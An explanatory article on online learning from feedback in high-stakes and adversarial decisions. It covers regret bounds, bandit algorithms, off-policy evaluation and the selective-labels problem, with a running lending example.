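# Online learning from feedback in high-stakes and adversarial decisions

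## What is online learning from feedback, and what makes a setting high-stakes or adversarial?

Online learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system repeatedly makes a decision, receives feedback and updates. For example, an advertising system might pick an advertisement for each visitor, record whether the visitor clicked, and adjust its later choices in response. In batch learning, the more familiar approach, engineers gather a fixed set of data, train a model on it once, and then put the model to use.

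The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives several reasons for preferring the loop. On a website, new information about users arrives constantly and can improve the next response. In spam filtering, the future does not resemble the past because senders keep changing what they send. In an adaptive medical trial, doctors use the results of completed treatments to choose the next ones, whereas a conventional trial fixes the size of each group in advance. Lenders, fraud teams and content moderators could want the loop for similar reasons. But in their work a wrong decision can do serious harm, some people have reasons to mislead the system, and people who are refused may want to know why, so methods that work well for advertisements may not work there.

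### The loop, and a lender that runs it

Each turn of the loop has four steps. A case arrives with whatever information the system has about it. The system applies its policy, the rule that turns this information into a decision. It then receives feedback on the decision, either immediately or much later. Finally, the system updates the policy and uses the new version on the next case.

An imaginary lender makes the steps concrete, and it will return throughout. It receives 1,000 applications a week. It gains 100 (in any currency) on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 900 on a default, and a rejected application brings in nothing and costs nothing. It learns the outcome of a loan after 12 months. If an applicant repays with probability $p$, the expected profit from approving is

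$$100p - 900(1-p) = 1000p - 900,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. So the lender approves when the chance of repayment exceeds 90%, and what it has to learn is how to estimate that chance.

A modest error in the estimate is expensive. Suppose the model estimates a 92% chance of repayment for 100 applicants each week, but such applicants repay only 85% of the time. The lender expects to make 2,000 a week on these loans but loses 5,000. Since the first outcomes arrive only after a year, the lender will have made about 5,200 such loans, at an expected cost of 260,000, before it can detect the error.

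Systems differ in how often they reach the fourth step, and some never reach it after release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol with a policy that stayed fixed during play. A fixed policy can be enough. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe a car-racing program that defeated human champions without learning after release. It could do this because its developers had an accurate simulator and the races did not change much from one to the next.

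Under periodic retraining, the operator collects feedback for weeks or months, fits a new version, tests it and swaps it in. Under continuous updating, the policy changes after every case or every few hours. The difference is one of degree, and a real system can combine the two. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system learns during use, its records are analyzed between releases, and a revised learner is then released. Behdin and colleagues go further and argue that a system that falls short of the best possible policy, and still receives a measure of its success, should never stop learning. This position is disputed, since every update can also make things worse. For the lender, update frequency is only part of the problem, because even a weekly update would still rest on loans made a year ago.

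### What the feedback reveals

How fast a system can learn depends heavily on how much each round of feedback reveals. With full feedback, the system learns how every action would have turned out. For example, an investor who bought one stock can look up the next day's prices for all the others and calculate how any other strategy would have performed.

In medical treatment, by contrast, a doctor sees the result of the treatment given but not what the other treatments would have done for that patient. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", where a gambler learns only about the arm he pulls. The learner therefore needs exploration, which means taking an action that does not look best now in order to learn its result. It may never find the better action if it explores too little, but exploring too much means it keeps taking bad ones.

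The lender gets one-sided feedback, unlike a doctor choosing between two drugs, who learns something whichever she prescribes. When the lender approves a loan, it eventually learns the value of both options, because it observes repayment or default and knows that a rejection would have brought zero. When it rejects an applicant, it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid, so it can't check its estimate. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

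Feedback can also be informative without measuring the result directly. A shop that sets a price learns whether the customer was willing to pay it, but not the most they would have paid. Someone who chooses between two answers shows which is better, but not how good either one is.

### Regret, and a learner that keeps it small

To judge a learner one needs a standard, and the obvious candidate, the total number of mistakes, turns out to be useless in the worst case. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), another textbook, considers a repeated choice between two options, one right and one wrong. Random guessing is wrong half the time on average, and against the least favourable sequence no method can promise better than that. The usual standard is therefore relative. Number the rounds from 1 to $T$, and write $\ell_t(a)$ for the loss, between 0 and 1, that rule $a$ would bring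 in round $t$. Following rule $a$ throughout would then cost $L(a) = \ell_1(a) + \ell_2(a) + \dots + \ell_T(a)$. If the learner, which may switch from one rule to another between rounds, loses $L_{\text{learner}}$ in total, its regret is

$$R_T = L_{\text{learner}} - \min_a L(a),$$

the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. If the learner's losses add up to 140 and those of the best rule to 120, the regret is 20. A "no-regret" learner, in the definition that *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) uses, is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as the rounds go on. The name is a little generous, because the total may keep growing.

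The basic method for achieving this is exponential weights, or Hedge. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) traces it to work in the 1990s by Vovk, by Littlestone and Warmuth, and by Freund and Schapire. Hedge starts by giving each candidate rule a weight of 1. In every round, it picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to the rule's weight, and follows it. It then multiplies each rule's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that rule's loss in the round and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how strongly losses change the weights.

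Suppose two rules each start with a weight of 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the first rule has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0, the first weight falls to $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61, and the second stays at 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.61, gives probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.62. A second round with the same losses would move them to about 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses were swapped in the second round instead, the two probabilities would be equal again, because only the accumulated losses count.

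The random choice is essential. Suppose one rule always picks option A, the other always picks B, and the learner chooses between them by a predictable procedure. An opponent who can predict each choice can make the other option correct every time. The learner is wrong in all $T$ rounds, while the better of the two rules is wrong in at most half of them. If the learner draws at random instead, the opponent may know the probabilities but cannot know the result of the draw in advance.

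With $K$ rules, the expected regret of Hedge is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2},$$

and the best choice of $\eta$ brings this down to $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. The argument is short. Every round in which the learner expects a loss shrinks the total of all the weights, so a large accumulated loss means a small total. Yet the total can never be smaller than the weight of the best rule, which has shrunk only as much as that rule's own losses require. The learner's loss therefore cannot run far ahead of the best rule's. Nothing in this depends on where the losses came from. As *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes, the bound holds for every sequence of losses, provided only that they stay within a fixed range.

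For two rules and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 37, or 0.037 per decision, and it requires a learning rate of about 0.037, much smaller than the 0.5 in the example. For large numbers of rules and rounds, the guarantee is within a factor of two of the best that any method can achieve. A simpler method that always follows the rule with the best record so far may do better when conditions are easy, but it has no such guarantee when they are hard.

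Low regret is a weak guarantee of safety for the lender. The regret bound grows with the size of the possible losses, and *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (2020) makes this explicit in its version of the theorem. The lender's result on each decision ranges from a gain of 100 to a loss of 900, a spread of 1,000, so a regret of 37 on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes about 37,000 in money over 1,000 decisions. That equals the losses on about 41 defaults, on top of whatever the best rule itself loses.

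Hedge also needs full feedback. Exp3, a variant for bandit feedback, uses estimates in place of the missing losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of the action it took and enters zero for all other actions. These estimates are correct on average but noisier, and the bound rises by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, from 37 to about 53 for two actions. The method works only if every action has some chance of being chosen, so if a lender never approves anyone below 90%, it cannot estimate the loss from approving those applicants.

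### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when the losses from a wrong decision are large, when nobody can reverse them, or when they fall on people other than those who profit from the system. The lender's losses are large because one default wipes out the gain on nine repaid loans. Gazi and colleagues give examples of the other two kinds from systems that support people's health, where exploration can harm or burden a person. Even a mild nuisance can have irreversible consequences in these systems, because a user who gets too many badly timed messages may delete the application, and the system can then no longer learn what would have suited her.

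Losses that fall unevenly are easier to overlook because they may be missing from the loss function. If the lender turns away someone who would have repaid, it forgoes a gain of 100, while the applicant may lose a home purchase or end up with a far more expensive loan. A learner that perfectly minimises the lender's losses would still give the applicant's harm no weight.

Behdin and colleagues mention very harmful events that are so rare that a system treats them as impossible, although their probability is not zero. No amount of ordinary feedback will correct this quickly. Hedge's guarantee also concerns expected regret, which is an average over the learner's own random choices, so a single unlucky run can do worse than the bound. This matters a good deal to a lender that gets only one run.

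### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In the theory of online learning, an adversary is whatever produces the losses, on the assumption that they may be the worst possible. It doesn't need a mind or a motive, and a guarantee against it holds for every sequence of losses, including one that results from a changing economy. In practice, the word refers to people with reasons to defeat the system, such as spammers who reword their messages to get past a filter or loan applicants who overstate their income.

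The two senses differ in whether the adversary reacts. An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the first round, while an adaptive one chooses them as the game proceeds and can respond to the learner's past actions. People with motives are adaptive, and *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* points out that regret is a much clearer benchmark against an oblivious adversary. Suppose the lender begins to favour applicants with many years in the same job, and applicants begin to exaggerate those years. Regret compares the lender's losses with those of some other fixed rule on the applications that actually came in. But if the lender had used that other rule from the start, applicants would have exaggerated something else, so regret doesn't measure how the lender would have done with it.

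In another respect, real people are easier opponents than the worst case. Lying takes effort and carries risk, and what they want is usually plain, so a designer can often predict which way they will try to sway the decision. But they can also falsify the feedback itself, which the basic theory rules out. Hedge can handle any sequence of true losses but cannot detect when a reported loss is false.

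### Where systems learn this way now

Public accounts of live learning come mostly from settings where feedback is quick and a single error does little harm. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders with a method that updates itself from the results of its own matches. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft estimates the method brings in more than 30 million dollars in additional revenue a year. They also report that Lyft ran extensive experiments before releasing it globally, because its engineers found a self-updating algorithm hard to trust. In medicine, Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials of phone-based programmes that learn when to send a person a health prompt. There is less public evidence for credit, fraud and moderation. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, counts more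 than 20 start-ups that sell some form of learning after release, with financial services and healthcare operations among their markets, but much of what it describes is storing notes and revising instructions with human approval.

The same is true of most large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained that developers adjust a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, in large batches before release, and that the weights then stay fixed. Praise or correction in a chat does not change them. A chatbot that appears to remember a user is reading stored text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* observes that this difference matters for safety, because an operator can delete a harmful document from stored text, but nobody can reliably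 remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Little had changed by late 2026. On 27 October, Google researchers presented a "sleep framework", in which a model would periodically move what it picked up during use into its weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the framework as research that may or may not reach products, and describes current products' knowledge as stopping at a cutoff date.

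The clearest exception is Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it passes, as often as every five hours. In the company's own comparison, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are small gains from a very large stream of data, and the conditions were favourable because most users react within an hour of a suggested edit and can reject a bad one. The lender waits a year to learn the outcome of each loan, and by then the money lent on a bad one is already lost.

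## How do recommender systems learn from feedback, and where do their methods stop working?

A recommender system chooses what to show each user, such as a video, a song or a news article, and learns from what the user does next. Large services collect millions of reactions a day and lose little from a poor recommendation, so their engineers have been able to try most of the practical methods for learning from live feedback. The lender could use nearly all of them, but several depend on conditions it doesn't have.

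### Learning from clicks and watch time

Few users rate what they see, so engineers turn behaviour into a reward. The simplest version gives 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Video services use watch time instead. The short-video platform in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) counts an "effective view" when a user watches for longer than a threshold, such as five seconds, that depends on the video's length. A "long view" has a stricter rule. Both measure engagement, which is a proxy for whether the user benefited.

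This feedback arrives quickly. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a system at Yandex Music that learns from plays, skips and likes and puts new weights into use every 10 minutes. Half of all listening events reach the live model within 45 minutes, while the lender's 12-month delay is more than 11,000 times as long. *Monolith* (2022) reports that the designers of a recommender at ByteDance gave up some system reliability so that it could learn in real time.

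Clicks also depend on what the system displayed and where. Users click more on items near the top of a page, so a model trained on clicks may overrate items shown there. An item that nobody sees gets no clicks, however good it is.

### Contextual bandits and LinUCB

A contextual bandit learns from bandit feedback and uses information about each case to choose its action. The simplest kind, called epsilon-greedy, usually picks the action with the best estimate and picks at random the rest of the time. This wastes effort, because the random picks include items that the system already knows to be poor. LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced, explores where it is still uncertain. It gives each article $a$ the score

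$$x_a^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_a^\top A_a^{-1}x_a}$$

and shows the article with the highest score. Here $x_a$ is a list of numbers that describes the user and the article, and $\hat\theta_a$ holds the weights that the system has estimated from earlier clicks, so the first term is the predicted click rate. The matrix $A_a$ accumulates the descriptions of the users who have already seen the article. The second term is therefore a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when few similar users have seen the article and shrinks as more of them do. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

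When the system has no information about users, the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ displays. With $\alpha = 1$, an article with an estimated click rate of 5% after 9,999 displays scores 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. A newer article with an estimate of 2% after 99 displays scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, so the system shows the newer one. If its click rate stays at 2%, its score falls to 0.06 after about 625 total displays, and the system goes back to the first article. A news site loses about 16 clicks by showing the newer article during this period. If the lender made the same number of extra trials on applicants with an 85% chance of repayment, it would expect to lose about 26,000.

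Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records from the main news panel of Yahoo's front page. In May 2009, Yahoo showed a randomly selected group of visitors an article chosen at random from a pool that human editors maintained. The researchers tuned the algorithms on one day of these records, about 4.7 million events, and compared them on a further week, about 36 million events. They went through the records in order and checked which article each algorithm would have chosen. If it matched the article the visitor had seen, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, they skipped the event. With $K$ articles in the pool, this replay keeps about one event in $K$. The events it keeps are a fair sample because the original choice was random.

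LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy method that ignored who the visitor was. Most of this gain came from the information about visitors, since epsilon-greedy with the same information gained 10.8%. The uncertainty bonus made more difference on the traffic used for exploration, where LinUCB gained 24.2% and epsilon-greedy with visitor information lost 1.2%. This is probably the more important result for anyone worried about losing clicks while the algorithm explores.

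No live visitor saw LinUCB's choices in that experiment. A companion paper by Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, compared replay with live tests at Yahoo and reported that the two agreed. The paper's guarantee for replay requires that the logged choices were random and that visits were independent and came from the same unchanging population.

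LinUCB is still in use. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retailer Target uses it to choose and order seven rows of suggested products from 18 candidates. The reward is a click, and the company retrains the model every day. In a live test of almost two weeks, clicks were 4.9% higher on the website and 2.4% higher in the app than with a fixed order that was the same for every product. These are Target's own figures, which it calls statistically significant but reports without intervals. The comparison can't separate the benefit of LinUCB's exploration from the benefit of adapting the page to the product.

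### Correcting the log with propensities

Testing every new policy live is slow and can be risky, so operators would like to judge new policies using records of old decisions, which is called off-policy evaluation. LinUCB's own records are poorly suited to this because the algorithm always makes the same choice in the same context between updates. Rath and colleagues concluded that they could not compare algorithms offline at all. Offline comparison becomes possible when the log contains random choices, as Yahoo's did.

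The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which divides by the probability of the action taken, as Exp3 does. Let $\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$ be the propensity, meaning the probability with which the old policy chose the action that it took in case $i$, and let $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$ be the probability that the new policy would choose it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the estimate of the new policy's average reward as

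$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the observed reward. A choice that was rare under the old policy and would be common under the new one gets a large weight, because each such record has to represent many cases in which the old policy did something else. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

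The estimate can also be extremely noisy. Suppose the lender has approved a certain group of applicants with probability 0.01 and wants to know what it would have earned by approving all of them. About 100 of 10,000 logged decisions will be approvals, each with a weight of 100. If one of those borrowers defaults instead of repaying, the reward for that loan falls by 1,000 and the estimate falls by $100 \times 1{,}000 / 10{,}000 = 10$ units per decision, half of the 20 that the lender expects to earn from an applicant with a 92% chance of repayment. If the true chance in this group is 85%, approving everyone would lose 50 per decision, but the estimate has a standard error of about 36. A result anywhere from −120 to +20 would be unsurprising, so 10,000 decisions may not show whether these loans are profitable.

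A useful check is the effective sample size, roughly the number of fully informative records that the weighted log is equivalent to. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) computes it as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. For the lender, this gives 100. Engineers can reduce the noise by capping the weights, but a cap of 20 would shrink the lender's estimate from −50 to −10 on average, which hides most of the loss. Another remedy, the doubly robust estimator, combines the weights with a model that predicts the outcomes, and is correct on average if either the propensities or the model is right.

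When a case involves several decisions in a row, the ratios multiply. If a new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each of the ten treatments a patient received, that patient's weight is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 from 500 patients for its tested policy, even with capped ratios. The paper also uses a fitted model of outcomes, to which this figure does not apply.

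Fitted models can also mislead, as Rhee (2026) found with a Korean stroke registry in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. Weighting left an effective sample of about 94 out of 44,894 patients, so Rhee relied mainly on a fitted model. The model first gave the learned policy a small advantage over physicians, 0.0069 on the study's reward scale (p = 0.048). But sicker patients had received more intensive treatment and had done worse, and the reward partly measured how ill they were on arrival. After Rhee adjusted for this, the advantage fell to 0.0033 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment may also have removed about a quarter of any real effect, but that wouldn't explain the whole drop.

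As with Exp3, no valid estimate exists for an action that the old policy never took. This case is more dangerous than a noisy one because the formula still produces a number, counting the unrecorded action as zero. A lender that never approved the 85% group would estimate that approving them breaks even, when it would actually lose 50 per decision. Sachdeva and colleagues show that more data will not help. In their example, all rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a policy worth −0.7 can look as good as one worth −0.1 if it puts at least 60% of its choices on untried actions.

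They examine three fixes: forbidding untried actions, predicting their rewards with a model, or allowing only policies that rarely use them. The third worked particularly well in their experiments. With this fix, the lender would stay close to its current approvals, which is safe enough but gives it no way to find out whom it wrongly rejects.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns live users to the current system or a new one, runs both over the same period and compares the results. Because assignment is random, other differences between the groups tend to average out, and the operator doesn't have to model what would have happened under the other system.

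A live test can also reveal benefits that don't show up in old records. *NEXT* (2026) describes a video recommender and argues that offline measures reward a system for repeating what users already watched. In live tests lasting several weeks on a platform with about 100 million users, watch time rose by 0.53%, while negative feedback, safety and response time did not worsen significantly.

Only a very large service can detect an effect that small. Suppose 5% of the loans approved by the lender's current model default, and a new model would cut that to 4%, a gain of 10 per loan. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs about 6,700 loans in each group. Even if it approved all of its 1,000 weekly applicants, it would need more than 13 weeks to make the loans and another 12 months to see the last outcomes, and by then both models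 might be out of date.

### Where the assumptions fail

The table lists six conditions that recommender methods tend to assume, and what happens when a lender, hospital or fraud team can't rely on them.

| Assumption | What breaks | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are cheap and reversible | A bad video wastes a few seconds. A default costs the lender 900, and a harmful treatment may do permanent damage. | Explore only where the operator and the people affected can bear the worst outcome. |
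| Feedback is fast and plentiful | The lender can repeat an error for a year before the first loan outcomes arrive. | Use earlier signals cautiously and allow for outcomes still to come. |
| Every action can be tried | A lender doesn't approve people it expects to default, and doctors won't give a treatment they believe is unsafe. | Randomise where this is acceptable, and treat the remaining cases as unknown. |
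| Users return often | Many people apply for a loan only occasionally, so the lender can't learn about each of them by trial and error. | Pool data from similar people and check who fits the average badly. |
| Users are mostly not adversaries | A fraudster can probe the system until a payment goes through. | Predict how people will respond, and limit exploration that they can exploit. |
| Nobody is owed a reason | A refused applicant won't accept a random draw as a reason, and an update can make an earlier explanation obsolete. | Record the model version and grounds for each decision, and don't refuse people at random. |

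Some of these conditions do not always hold even in recommendation. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) notes that live exploration can have a noticeable cost for an advertising system, so its designers train a model to score advertisements that users have not seen. Conversions can also be slow. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes message selection at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where the result that matters appears only weeks later and teams train on a substitute that appears sooner.

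Return visits seem to be the least essential of the six. Most visitors to Target's web test pages were not logged in, yet clicks rose more there than in the app, where the company knows its users better. The method needs many similar cases, which a large lender may have.

The harm done by errors is harder to avoid. Gazi and colleagues point out that algorithms with good long-run guarantees can perform very poorly at first, when they have little data. A news site can make up for a bad first week over years of traffic, but later improvements don't help patients who have already received the wrong treatment. Random exploration is also riskier when someone is trying to exploit it. If a fraud system lets 1% of suspicious payments through at random to learn from them, a criminal who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

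### What carries over

This work is still relevant to lenders and hospitals. Medicine relied on randomised trials long before websites did, and Gazi and colleagues describe adaptive experiments, including adaptive clinical trials, as a mature use of online learning. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using data from an ordinary A/B test to predict whether a contextual bandit would do better, before anyone runs the bandit. This should appeal to operators that can't risk a failed trial.

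Logging propensities also takes little work if the system records them when it makes the decision. Thumbtack had assigned messages almost uniformly at random, so Lee and colleagues knew the propensities and could evaluate other policies despite the delay. They caution that when several messages are compared using one log, a carelessly computed interval can make every candidate look significant when none is. A lender that randomised some of its approvals could also evaluate other policies from its log, but the 100 loans in the earlier example would cost it about 5,000 in expectation.

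Uncertainty estimates may be the most useful thing for a lender to borrow from recommender systems, but the lender might want to use them in the opposite way. LinUCB adds the uncertainty to its estimate, which favours unfamiliar choices. Gazi and colleagues mention that a system can subtract it instead. If an applicant has an estimated repayment chance of 92% with a margin of four percentage points, a lender that adds the margin would use 96% and approve, while one that subtracts it would use 88% and reject. Subtracting protects the lender from a costly mistake, but the lender never sees whether that applicant would have repaid.

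## How can a system learn when it sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts?

A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. The lender has selective labels because it never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) sets out this problem for machine learning using the example of bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases the defendant.

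Doctors have a similar problem when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces this problem, called "verification bias", to work from 1983. A hospital could in principle order the missing test later, because a patient has the disease or doesn't, whether or not anyone tests for it. The lender can't do this, because a loan it never made has no outcome.

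### Why retraining can preserve a mistake

Suppose 1,000 people with little credit history apply to a lender for loans each year. The lender's model estimates that 85% of them would repay, but the true figure is 95%. The lender profits only if more than 90% repay, so it refuses them all. Every month it retrains the model on the loans it has made, none of which went to this group. After ten years, it has refused 10,000 people and still has no direct evidence of whether they would have repaid.

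The lender also made the opposite mistake, approving applicants whose repayment rate it estimated at 92% when the true rate was 85%, but it saw those defaults after a year. A lender that retrains only on its own loans will therefore tend to correct its overoptimistic estimates and keep its overpessimistic ones.

Retraining can also make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example of a model with a single weight, where all the cases it accepts have the same feature value and turn out well. A larger weight always fits these cases better, so retraining raises the weight to the largest value allowed. The refused cases might have kept the weight smaller, but they are not in the data.

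The lender's own checks may not reveal the problem. For each group, it might calculate what share of the people who would repay get a loan. If it uses only approved applicants, the answer is always 100%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how to measure disparities between groups using predicted outcomes for the people refused, so the result depends on the predictions. Comparing approval rates requires no outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the refusals were mistaken.

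### Filling in the missing outcomes

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that no one can tell from the data alone what a detained defendant would have done if released. Every method of correcting for such missing outcomes therefore relies on some assumption. The crudest method is to count every refused case as a failure. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman report that this approach is common in résumé screening, but object that it confuses the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

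A more careful analyst can train a model on the accepted cases and use it to predict the missing outcomes (imputation), or use the propensities described earlier to give extra weight to the accepted cases that most resemble the refused ones. Both methods assume that outcomes are "missing at random" given the recorded information. For the lender, this means that approved and refused applicants with identical records would repay at the same rate. That would be false if a loan officer had refused some applicants because of something worrying in a conversation and never written it down.

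Reweighting also needs every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval, a condition called overlap. Imputation can produce an estimate without overlap, but only by extending a pattern from other kinds of applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both assumptions to obtain a single estimate and, for some loss functions, gives a range when unrecorded information may have influenced the decisions. Such a range can be very wide. If a lender approves 60% of applicants and 95% of those repay, the repayment rate for the whole pool could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. For a group that the lender always refuses, the range is 0% to 100%.

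Expert judgment can substitute for some of the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates models on observed outcomes where they exist and on clinicians' guesses elsewhere, and keeps the two sets of results separate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses experts' decisions as training labels where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know the answer, but for the lender it would count ten years of mistaken refusals as correct decisions.

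A system might also use other systems' models to learn about the cases it rejects. *Feedback Loops in Interactive Machine Learning* (Narang, 2026) studies competing services that each learn only from their own users and so become worse at serving everyone else. Narang proposes that each service get predictions about its missing users from competitors' models, and proves that this works if those models are informative enough. To use this method, the lender would need a competitor that had lent to the group it refuses.

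### Using differences between decision-makers

Decision-makers often disagree, which can help when some information is unrecorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this disagreement in a method they call contraction. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and uses a model to pick the 10 riskiest to detain. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them, so the analyst can compare them with the outcomes of the 80 the strict judge released. If 8 of the model's group and 12 of the strict judge's group failed to return, the model was better at selecting whom to detain.

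The comparison depends on the two judges receiving similar defendants, which is plausible if the court assigns cases more or less at random. We also learn nothing from it about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. Other methods use differences in leniency to study defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain. These methods usually assume monotonicity, which means that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would.

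In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the near-random assignment of judges to evaluate a model of bail decisions in New York. In their simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduced the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. They use "crime" as shorthand for outcomes that include failing to return to court. The proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail also fell.

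These are large effects, but no judge used the model, and judges may have aims that the model doesn't include. Ashesh Rambachan later studied 758,027 bail decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he stresses that replacing judges with algorithms would not necessarily be better, because that depends on the justice system's goals.

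*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures whether people improve on an algorithm when they override it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that give common heuristics for selective labels a firmer statistical basis.

Learning from accepted cases becomes harder once a machine makes the decisions. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) argues that an algorithm can remove the human bias in its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough, because inconsistent decisions act like small experiments. A lender that applies a strict 90% cutoff to every applicant has no such noise and would have to add some deliberately.

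### Apple tasting

Computer scientists study this situation as "apple tasting", a model that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced. A grower wants to sell good apples and discard bad ones, but can learn whether an apple is good only by tasting it, and a tasted apple can't be sold. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, showed that parole has the same structure, because only releasing a prisoner produces feedback. A mistake is either releasing someone who reoffends or detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

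The algorithm starts with an ordinary online classifier, which predicts whether each prisoner will reoffend. If the classifier predicts no crime, the system releases the prisoner. Otherwise, the system usually keeps the prisoner, but with a small probability $p$ it releases them anyway and observes whether they reoffend.

To choose $p$, suppose that there are $T$ cases and that the classifier, with full feedback, would make at most $M_+$ wrong releases and $M_-$ wrong refusals. Overrides add at most about $pT$ wrong releases. The classifier can learn from a wrong refusal only when an override reveals it, which happens once in every $1/p$ wrong refusals on average, so the system makes about $M_-/p$ of them. The sum $pT + M_-/p$ is smallest when $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, which gives the bound that Ensign and colleagues take from Helmbold and his co-authors:

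$$\text{expected mistakes} \le M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

With 10,000 cases and 25 mistakes of each kind, the system overrides 5% of refusals and makes an expected total of at most 1,025 mistakes, or about 10% of its decisions. With a million cases, it overrides 0.5% of refusals and the expected total is at most 10,025, or about 1%. This guarantee does not apply to a system that never overrides its refusals.

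The bound counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a bad loan costs the lender nine times as much as refusing a good one. With the lender's costs, the best override probability is one third as large. The argument also assumes that feedback arrives before the next decision, but the lender waits a year for it.

How many extra mistakes one-sided feedback causes depends on the set of rules the learner can choose from. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) consider the case where one of the rules makes no mistakes. They prove that, as the number of cases $T$ increases, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows like $\sqrt{T}$, or grows in proportion to $T$. With full feedback, $\sqrt{T}$ growth doesn't occur, so for some sets of rules it is due entirely to not seeing the outcomes of refused cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies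 a learner that can choose which case to decide next, as a lender with a backlog of applications might.

### What 200 trial loans would cost

The lender could apply the same idea to the group it always refuses. If 85% of the group would repay, each trial loan would lose 50 on average, so 200 trial loans would lose an average of 10,000. But if 95% would repay, each loan would earn 50 on average, so with 1,000 applicants a year, a lender that never tests its belief about the group would forgo an expected profit of 50,000 a year.

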